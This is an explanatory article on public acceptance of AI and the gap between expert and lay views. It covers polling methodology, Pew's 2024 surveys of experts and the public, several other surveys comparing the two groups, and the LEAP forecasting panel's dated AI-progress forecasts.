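# Public Acceptance of AI and Automation, and the Gap Between Expert and Lay Views

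## What acceptance of AI means and how surveys measure it

Public acceptance of AI is the willingness of ordinary people to use AI systems, or to let others use them nearby. Research on acceptance also covers automated products such as driverless cars. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, and some comes from experiments and records of actual use. On many questions, AI experts, meaning people whose work or research concerns AI, give more favourable answers than the public does. The expert-public gap is the difference between the two groups' answers to the same question, measured in percentage points or, for forecasts, in years. The main questions are how large this gap is, what explains it, and whether people's poll answers predict what they go on to use.

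### Attitude, expectation, willingness and use

Reports of polls on AI often fail to distinguish four things. An attitude is what a person says they think or feel about a technology. An expectation is a prediction of what the technology will do, or when. It doesn't imply approval, since someone can be certain that machines will take over their trade and dread it. Stated willingness is what people say they would do, such as ride in a driverless car or let software read a medical scan. Use is what they actually do, as shown by trip records and sales figures. Acceptance covers both stated willingness and use.

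People can expect a technology to arrive and still be afraid to use it. For *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), AAA, the American federation of motor clubs, interviewed 1,008 people by telephone. It found that 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, and 71% would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Those shares add up to 126%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of the sample held both views.

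Respondents who were sceptical about self-driving cars by 2029 based their expectations largely on guesses about other people's attitudes. In a fact sheet on the same poll, AAA (2019) lists their most common reasons. Of these sceptics, 53% said people would not trust the cars and 52% said people would not want to give up driving, while only 34% said the technology would not be ready. Comfort also varied with how the vehicle would be used. About half of respondents (53%) would be comfortable with self-driving people movers at airports and theme parks, 44% with deliveries of food or packages, and 19% with a car that carried their children or loved ones.

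These answers do not measure use, since people may use a technology they fear, as frightened aeroplane passengers do. AAA could not have compared the answers with car owners' behaviour, because the most advanced systems on sale in 2019 still required drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. The closest evidence from experience was that drivers whose cars had one of four assistance features, such as lane keeping, were about 68% more likely to trust those features than drivers without them. AAA takes this to mean that experience with the features makes people more comfortable with them. It may, but people who already trusted the features were also more likely to buy them.

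The phrase "the ability to drive themselves" is also looser than the terms engineers use. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out six levels, with the human driving at Levels 0 to 2 and the car driving at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 0 the car only warns the driver or steps in briefly, as with automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 car steers or controls its speed. A Level 2 car does both at once (partial automation), but the human must supervise at all times, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car never requires this but drives itself only under limited conditions, while a Level 5 car can drive itself everywhere. The driverless taxi is the standard example of Level 4. Someone asked about cars that drive themselves may picture anything from Level 2 up.

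### How a poll finds its respondents

A national survey can question only a few thousand people, so its accuracy depends heavily on how they are chosen. A probability panel recruits people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel run by Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Pew draws home addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household, and selects the adult with the next birthday. Those who join take surveys regularly, nearly all of them online and a few by telephone.

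People invited at random can still choose not to respond, however. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 91% of the panel members invited took part. But only 11% of the people approached had answered the original recruitment survey, 73% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four figures gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

Weighting partly corrects for differences between the people who answer a survey and the population. Suppose that people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents. The pollster then counts each young respondent's answer twice, and each older respondent's answer as 80/90, or about 0.89, of an answer. Pew weights its surveys by age, sex, education, race, party, religion and several other traits, including how often people use the internet, which is useful when the questions concern technology.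 Weighting by these traits cannot correct for differences within a group between people who respond and people who don't. If the young people who answer surveys like AI better than the young people who ignore them, the weighted results will still overstate how much young people like AI.

An opt-in sample consists of volunteers recruited through social media advertisements, reward sites or a panel's own sign-up page. Pollsters weight these samples too, but the results are less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks from sources such as official surveys and vote counts. The probability panels missed by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples' larger errors included overstating the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points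 and understating the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12.

Pew runs a probability panel and so has a stake in the result, but the gap was large. Even the worst probability panel had a smaller error (3.0 points) than the best opt-in sample (5.0). Probability panels also over-represent people who join groups and vote, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Verasight, a polling company with a commercial interest in the dispute, cites an analysis of 355 pre-election surveys from 2020 in which all 81 probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote.

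There is no official count of opinions about AI to check a survey against, so a bad sample is harder to spot. NORC, another research organisation with a probability panel, warns that volunteers tend to be more digitally connected than everyone else. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the answers of 1,099 Americans from Ipsos and other commercial panels with those of 1,510 from Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics. After weighting, the two samples differed on 82% of the items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos group and 57% in the Prolific group. Far more of the Prolific group had held a conversation with a robot or an AI (64% against 29%), but neither this kind of experience nor age, income or politics reliably explained the differences in attitude. The researchers call the Ipsos sample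 nationally representative, but it too came from online panels with quotas, so the comparison is better evidence that such figures depend on the sample than that 66% is correct.

Some survey volunteers are AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person. Human pranksters and bored respondents also distort results. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll that led *The Economist* to report that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a figure that was almost certainly wrong.

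### The margin of error

Even a flawless random sample will differ from the population by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, then at the customary 95% level of confidence

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

If half of 1,000 respondents say yes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The true share probably lies between 47% and 53%, in the sense that if the pollster repeated the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true share.

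AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, explains that the margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and that pollsters usually quote this figure. For an answer that only 10% give, the same 1,000 people yield a margin of 1.9 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, adding a second thousand respondents reduces the widest margin only from 3.1 points to 2.2. For the same reason, a subgroup of 200 people within a larger poll has a margin of 6.9 points.

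Weighting widens the margin of error further because some answers count for more than others, which statisticians call the design effect. For Pew's 5,410 respondents, the formula for an unweighted random sample gives a margin of 1.3 points. Pew reports 1.6, the margin that an unweighted sample of roughly 3,750 would have. For AAA's 1,008 interviews, the formula gives 3.1 points, but AAA reports 4, probably because of its weighting.

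Comparisons between poll figures have a larger margin of error than single figures. Within one poll, the margin for one answer's lead over another is about twice the published margin, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. For a change in the same answer between two separate polls, the margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. With two polls of 1,000 people each, that is 4.4 points, so a three-point rise from one year to the next could easily be chance. Several small rises in a row are better evidence of a real change than one.

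The margin of error covers only chance variation in who gets sampled. It leaves out errors from badly worded questions and from people who never reply, which is one reason Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of survey research, called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). It has no meaning for opt-in polls, because nobody knows what chance each person had of getting into the sample. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval" for these polls, which looks the same in print but rests on modelling assumptions that, AAPOR cautions, may be hard to validate.

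### "Not sure" and the middle answer

The answer options a survey offers can change its main result by more than the margin of error. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans eight questions about policies such as the minimum wage and the estate tax. A randomly chosen half saw a "don't know" option. The other half could support, oppose or skip, and they skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. In the group offered "don't know", 15% of answers were "don't know" or blank, and average support for the policies was 58.8%, compared with 67.3% in the other group.

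Adding a "don't know" option drew away both supporters and opponents, and hardly anyone turned against the policies. Among people who still gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by about one point on average, too little to rule out chance. On the estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know", and there was no longer a majority for abolishing it. The balance moved more among people who knew little about politics, by ten points on that tax, so the option probably matters most for subjects that many people have barely thought about.

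There are reasonable arguments for leaving out the "no opinion" option. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the concern that it lets people who do have a view avoid the effort of working it out. Elkjær and Wlezien's results are consistent with people choosing the option out of real ignorance on obscure subjects and sometimes out of laziness on familiar ones.

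AAA's polls show how unsure answers can affect a trend. In its 2017 survey, 19% of respondents would trust a self-driving car and 4% were unsure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*. The 2020 figures were 12% and 28%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Reluctance Still High Regarding Self-Driving Vehicles*. Trust appears to have fallen by more than a third, but if unsure respondents are excluded, it fell from about 20% to about 17%, which could be due to chance in polls of roughly a thousand people. A change in the question could explain the increase in unsure answers as easily as a change in opinion.

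A middle answer can also hide ignorance, although survey researchers usually treat it as a neutral attitude, halfway between very negative and very positive. For *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith had interviewers question 3,113 people in Britain in 2008, each about either the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The interviewers asked anyone who chose "neither agree nor disagree" why, and between three quarters and nine tenths of them turned out to have no opinion. Adding an explicit "don't know" to the answer card for a second sample did not shrink the middle group. The researchers had picked obscure subjects on purpose, and the hidden share is probably smaller for AI, which most people have at least heard of. A middle answer with some content, such as Pew's "equally concerned and excited" about AI, should also attract fewer people who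 merely want to avoid admitting that they do not know.

### Why expert samples go unweighted

Pollsters can weight a survey only if they know the makeup of the population it is meant to represent. Governments count adults by age and schooling, but nobody keeps a register of AI experts, and researchers disagree about who qualifies as one. For its 2024 survey, Pew compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 12% of them completed the questionnaire. Pew left their answers unweighted, and McClain and colleagues say that the results represent only the experts who replied. Men made up 74% of that group. Nobody can say whether men were overrepresented, which matters because they were considerably more optimistic about AI than the women.

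Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the experts, which matches the simple formula for a random sample of 1,013 people. But Pew wrote to all 7,933 people on its list whose email addresses it could find, rather than a random sample of them. Chance in selecting people therefore adds little error, and most of the uncertainty comes from who chose to reply and who was never on the list, which no formula covers. Unrepresentative replies alone could produce a five-point gap between experts and the public, but they would have to be very unrepresentative to produce a gap of 40 points.

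## The same questions put to AI experts and the American public

Pew's 2024 surveys are among the few that asked AI experts and the public in the same country the same questions at about the same time. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel in August and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts all lived in the United States and had been authors or presenters at conferences. These conferences included NeurIPS, a large research meeting, as well as trade shows and smaller gatherings on the ethics of algorithms, so some of these experts apply or study AI rather than build it. According to McClain and colleagues, 66% of the experts worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, and 40% were still students.

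### Wide gaps on benefits, narrow ones on some harms

The table gives the share of each group that chose the answer in the first column. "Highly concerned" combines "extremely" and "very" concerned, and the predictions cover the next 20 years.

| Answer | Experts (%) | Public (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74 | 17 | +57 |
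| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76 | 24 | +52 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | +50 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 | +48 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 | +40 |
| Positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 | +39 |
| I will one day trust AI with important decisions | 51 | 13 | +38 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 | +36 |
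| Highly concerned about job loss | 25 | 56 | −31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 | −25 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 | −20 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 57 | 55 | +2 |
| Positive effect on elections | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56 | 58 | −2 |
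| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The public's low scores on benefits only partly reflect opposition. Among the public, 35% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, 33% thought good and bad effects would balance, and 16% were unsure. A third were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9% of experts. But uncertainty explains little of the gap between the two groups. Among people who gave a definite answer about themselves, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, a gap of 48 points, compared with 52 when unsure respondents are included.

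Experts worried less than the public about some harms from AI, but as much or more about others. They were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information, and 61% of them expected AI to damage elections, compared with 50% of the public. The public worried much more about losing jobs and human contact, and somewhat more about criminals using AI to impersonate people (78% against 65%). Experts were therefore more optimistic than the public about work, health and personal benefit, but generally not about information and politics.

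Experts and the public agree less about control than the table suggests. Similar shares wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 19% of the public. The public was also more likely to answer "not sure" (26%, compared with 4% of experts). Excluding those answers, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control. Fifty-nine percent of the public said they had little or no say in whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 46% of experts. These answers measure how much control people believe they have, and experts who feel in control may be wrong.

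Experts and the public agreed more closely on regulation. More than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI, while 28% of experts and 21% of the public worried that it would go too far. In addition, 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

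### Jobs in general and particular jobs

Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in ten occupations. Each respondent saw five of them, so about 500 experts answered each question, and a difference of less than about 5 points could be due to chance.

| Occupation | Experts expecting fewer jobs (%) | Public expecting fewer jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 62 | 33 |
| Lawyers | 38 | 23 |
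| Software engineers | 50 | 48 |
| Journalists | 60 | 59 |
| Cashiers | 73 | 73 |
| Mental health therapists | 27 | 29 |
| Factory workers | 60 | 67 |
| Medical doctors | 18 | 28 |
| Musicians | 35 | 45 |
| Teachers | 31 | 43 |

The public was generally more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on work, but truck driving was an exception. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses for truck drivers. Among the public, 42% thought AI would make little difference and 21% were unsure. The most likely reason is that the two groups disagree about what AI can do. When Pew asked whether AI could already do certain tasks better than the people paid to do them, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said it could drive someone from one place to another better.

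People who think highly of AI do not always expect it to eliminate jobs. Experts were also more likely than the public to think AI better than professionals at medical diagnosis (41% against 26%), but less likely to expect it to reduce the number of doctors. Presumably many of them think of diagnostic software as a tool for doctors and of self-driving trucks as a replacement for drivers.

Averaged over the ten occupations, 45% of both experts and the public expected fewer jobs, but the public was 25 points more likely to expect a loss when Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole. The occupation averages match partly because the public answered "not sure" far more often. Excluding those answers, the averages are about 47% for experts and 55% for the public. That gap is still much smaller than the one on total employment, which is about 33 points when calculated the same way.

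The ten occupations are not a representative sample of the labour market, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that experts and the public disagree less about how many familiar occupations AI will shrink than about whether new work will make up for the losses. An expert can expect fewer cashiers and journalists without expecting fewer jobs overall. 19% of experts expected AI to increase the total number of jobs and 33% expected little change, compared with 5% and 14% of the public. It is unclear from these questions whether the public's answer comes from a considered view about new jobs or from a general unease about AI.

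### How much the make-up of the expert sample matters

Men, who made up most of the expert sample, were more optimistic than women in both groups. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the figures were 22% and 12%. The surplus of men therefore inflates the experts' optimism, and a simple calculation shows by how much. If men and women counted equally, the expert figure would be

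(63 + 36) / 2 = 49.5%

instead of 56%. The gap with the public's 17% would then be 32.5 points instead of 39, so the imbalance between the sexes explains about a sixth of it. The gap is also much wider among men (41 points) than among women (24 points), although female experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public.

Age made almost no difference among the experts, with 57% of those under 30 positive compared with 54% of those aged 45 or over. A sample with fewer students and more senior experts would therefore probably have produced similar results.

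Ethnicity could matter more. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public survey, who mostly answered in English, expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public overall. McClain and colleagues do not give the experts' answers by ethnicity, because too few Black and Hispanic experts replied. But adjusting the public sample to match the experts' ethnic make-up would raise the public's figure to about 24%. Matching the experts' ratio of men to women instead would raise it to about 20%. If the two effects add up, the public's figure becomes 27%, and a gap of about 29 points remains.

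Education is harder to control for, because about 86% of the experts had postgraduate training and the published tables do not break down the public's answers by schooling. Part of the remaining gap may therefore reflect education and have little to do with AI.

Nearly nine in ten of the experts on Pew's list never replied. Non-response may well have widened the gap between experts and the public, but it is very unlikely to have created it. For the whole list to be no more optimistic than the public, the share of non-respondents expecting a positive effect would have to be below 12%. That would make them more pessimistic than the average American, which is hard to believe of people who write papers about AI.

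### Other surveys of experts and the public

Surveys elsewhere also find experts more favourable, though their results differ on how far this extends to risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 4,260 researchers around the world who had posted AI papers online with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

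When choosing from a list of possible harms, however, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Their fourth choices differed, with the public choosing worse customer service and the researchers choosing reduced social interaction. This resembles the American pattern, in which experts and the public differ widely on benefits but only slightly on misuse of information.

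The British comparison is looser than Pew's, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the public did. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in Britain did not give markedly different answers. Two people can also both rank cybercrime among their top three harms without being equally worried about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample by how they rated both the risks and the benefits of AI. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of scientists were plainly positive, compared with 4% of the public. Asking people only whether they are more excited or more concerned would not reveal how many hold both views.

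German evidence also points to a gap on risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each outcome was, and how good or bad it would be overall. Experts rated the outcomes as more likely, more beneficial and less risky than the public did. When judging how good an outcome would be overall, experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

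This last result means that agreement about the facts might not close the gap, since an expert and a layperson who saw the same risks and benefits in a technology could still judge it differently. The groups were closest on medical diagnosis and criminal use, and far apart on letting AI decide court cases or political questions. But each of the 119 experts rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts judged any one statement. The averages over all 71 are therefore much more reliable than the result for a single topic.

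Both groups were much more pessimistic in a smaller, mostly European survey from 2025. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI, with 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. Over the next ten years, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public expected a positive effect. In Pew's survey, which asked about the next 20 years, the figures were 56% and 17%.

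Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange site, and encouraged people to pass the questionnaire on. People with strong feelings about AI had more reason to take part, and 30% of the public sample worked in technology. The results therefore don't show that expert optimism collapsed after 2024. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either group's level of optimism, but it is still weak because so few practitioners took part.

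The size of the gap in both surveys also depends on which answer is compared. The gap in the share expecting a positive future effect was 23 points in Loakman and Lin's survey and 39 in Pew's. The gap in the share expecting a negative one was 26 points in Loakman and Lin's (51% against 77%) and 20 in Pew's (15% against 35%). A headline saying the gap widened or narrowed from one survey to another may therefore reflect only which answer was compared.

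### Which experts

All of these surveys recruited people who build, apply or study AI in general. Specialists in its dangers are much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel was 272 people with experience in AI governance, safety or related research. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of risk would do within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards.

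For 18 of the 24, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe over a five-year period was at least 10%. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. "Catastrophe" here includes outcomes well short of human extinction, such as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

The experts Pew surveyed seem much less worried than Saeri and colleagues' panel. Only 20% of Pew's experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 46% thought it unlikely. The public was more worried, at 35% and 18%. Experts are usually less worried than the public on this question, but if Pew had surveyed Saeri and colleagues' panel, the gap might well have been reversed. This is a guess, because no member of the public answered the Delphi questions, and giving a probability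 for a defined loss is different from calling an undefined harm "very likely".

Neither group of experts is neutral, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, and people who find it promising are more likely to build it. Saeri and colleagues also let some participants nominate themselves, asked participants about severity only in areas they knew well, and acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general. Few researchers in general put existential risk first. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named an existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named job losses. Forecasting panels, which select people in another way, give different answers.

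Any account of "what experts think" therefore needs to describe the experts. Pew's sample reflects the mood of American AI researchers reasonably well but is a poor guide to what risk specialists believe.

### Explanations for the gap

Experts might be more favourable because they know more about AI, profit from it, get more use out of it, or trust the institutions that run it. Pew's design cannot properly separate these explanations, because AI researchers differ from the average adult in all of these ways. Pew also measured each group only once, so its data can't show whether working on AI made people optimistic or optimists chose to work on AI. A better test would follow students from before they entered the field, or teach a random half of a group of laypeople about AI and compare their views with those of the rest. The existing surveys can still show that some explanations are too small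 to account for the gap.

Trust in institutions is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. The experts' confidence in government and companies was only slightly higher than the public's. University experts are the clearest example, as 60% of them had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%. Yet 55% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public.

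Material interest deserves more weight. Practitioners' jobs often pay much better than other people's, and Loakman and Lin raise this as a possible conflict of interest. If pay were the main cause, company staff should be much more favourable than academics. They were more favourable, but not by much:

| Experts' answer | University (%) | Company (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 55 | 63 |
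| More excited than concerned | 45 | 54 |
| AI is more likely to benefit me | 75 | 80 |
| Little or no confidence in companies | 60 | 39 |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 61 | 50 |

With roughly 210 company experts in the sample, a difference of about 8 points is near the limit of what chance could produce, so only the last two rows show a clear split. Company experts were much more inclined to trust companies. Self-interest could explain this, but so could the fact that people who trust companies are more willing to join them.

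This test is limited because academics also have a stake in AI. Their grants, reputations and job prospects depend on the field, and many of Pew's academics were students with a career ahead of them. The comparison shows that a company salary adds little to the general optimism, but it doesn't measure the effect of the larger stake that everyone in the field shares. That stake may be considerable, since 76% of the experts expected to gain personally from AI.

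Questions about training data offer a narrower test of self-interest, because developers gain directly from free material. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics sided with the public, according to Tech Brew (2025). Loakman and Lin found a much larger difference on a similar question. In their survey, 31% of practitioners, most of them academics, would allow training on public data without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Self-interest could explain either result, but the differences vary so much in size that neither is strong evidence about the wider gap between experts and the public.

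In 2024, about 98% of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the American public. Among users, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public called chatbots extremely or very helpful. Combining these figures, about 60% of all the experts and 11% of all American adults had found chatbots that helpful. This difference probably affected their opinions. A researcher who writes code all day has more use for a chatbot than a nurse or a bricklayer, and may reasonably expect AI to make people more productive.

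Using AI does not seem to be enough to make people approve of it. More than half of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey used chatbots in their free time, yet the great majority thought AI's effect on society was negative. How much people benefit from the tools may matter more than whether they have tried them. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already like AI may judge its help more generously.

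The remaining explanation is knowledge. Summarising the British survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the view that people are wary of a technology because they don't understand it. Some evidence supports this view. In a 2020 comparison by Crockett and colleagues, reviewed by Brauner and colleagues, computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it. In Pew's surveys, 79% of experts thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Many people may not realise that AI sorts their email or chooses what they see online, although the two groups may also mean different things by "AI".

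The evidence against a simple version of the deficit model is stronger. If knowledge dispelled fear, experts should be less worried than the public on every issue, but they were not less worried about bias, false information and elections. Brauner and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. They cite an older comparison by Siegrist and colleagues on nanotechnology, where the differences between experts and laypeople also went beyond what each group knew.

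The split between male and female experts also makes it harder to attribute the gap between experts and the public to knowledge. Both groups qualified for the survey in the same way, but their answers on AI's effect on the country differed by 27 points, more than two thirds of the gap between experts and the public. Women may be more common in subfields that study AI's harms, in which case part of the split would reflect a difference in knowledge. Female experts may also be more likely to think that the people building AI overlook women. Among female experts, 27% thought that AI designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts.

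Knowledge probably shapes particular judgments, such as whether a truck can drive itself, without determining how people feel about the result. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, provide the clearest case of such judgments and feelings diverging. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about machines with subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and to feel things such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher put the chance that such a system would exist by 2034 at 25%, and the median member of the public at 30%. For 2100 the figures were 70% and 60%. Across all the forecasts, the two groups' timelines did not differ significantly.

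The public and researchers differed widely on what to do about it. Only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 41% of the public. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate immediately, while researchers were almost evenly divided, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The agreement about regulation in Pew's surveys therefore has limits, since experts may share the public's worry that the government will do too little and still resist a specific restriction on their own work.

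The two groups gave similar timelines but differed in other beliefs. The public's median estimate of the chance that machines would never have subjective experience was 25%, against 10% for the experts. The public was also more inclined to think that machines with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than machines without it (59% against 46%). Part of the disagreement over bans may therefore come from different estimates of the danger, and the rest from different views about how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it.

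## Forecasts of AI progress by experts and the public, checked against events

Anyone can see how far off a forecast with a number and a date was once the date has passed, but answers to Pew's questions can't be checked this way because "a positive effect on the country" has no agreed measure. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting dated, numerical forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public since June 2025. It runs a survey, or "wave", roughly every month as part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

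### The panel and its scoring

At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. They were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The organisers recruited them from lists of about 4,000 names, so fewer than one in ten joined, a lower rate than the 12% in Pew's expert survey.

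The organisers knew enough about the people they first invited to weight the experts' answers, which Pew could not do. The share of people with ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement many of whose members worry about AI, rose from 14% of those invited to 28% of those who responded, while the share of staff from the top AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. Weighting largely corrected both imbalances and hardly changed the results.

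Most of the superforecasters earned the title by ranking among the most accurate 2% in a forecasting tournament on world affairs sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The members of the public are an unusual group of volunteers. Through a site that pays study participants, the institute invited about 2,600 people who had already put a lot of work into its earlier projects, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree, and weighted the whole sample by age, sex, race, income, education and party. Members of the public earn $8 a survey and spend a median of 29 minutes on each one. Experts earn $2,000 a year and spend 44 minutes on each survey, while superforecasters earn $1,000 a year and spend 90 minutes.

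Participants see background information and past figures before they answer. When asked whether an event will happen, they give a probability. When asked about a quantity, such as a test score, they usually give low, middle and high forecasts. They think the true figure has a 25% chance of being below the low forecast, an equal chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 25% chance of being above the high one.

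The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest answers. For probabilities it uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If a forecaster privately believes that the chance is *q*, the score they should expect is

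*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so adjusting the answer up or down makes the expected score worse. The rule for quantities works similarly. For example, on the low forecast, it penalizes an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top scorers could still tempt people to give extreme answers. The incentive to answer honestly is presumably also weak for questions about 2040, since nobody will know the results for years.

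Where possible, the institute settles questions with published data or new research. If there are no data, it plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the day. It will never settle some questions, such as how important AI will be compared with past technologies.

### How far apart the groups are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports wave 8, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of its questions use the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The table gives each group's median forecast on these two questions and on three from 2025.

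| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

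The public usually expects slower progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves, all of them forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant faster progress. The public expected slower progress than the experts on 71% of these and faster progress on 21%. But the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

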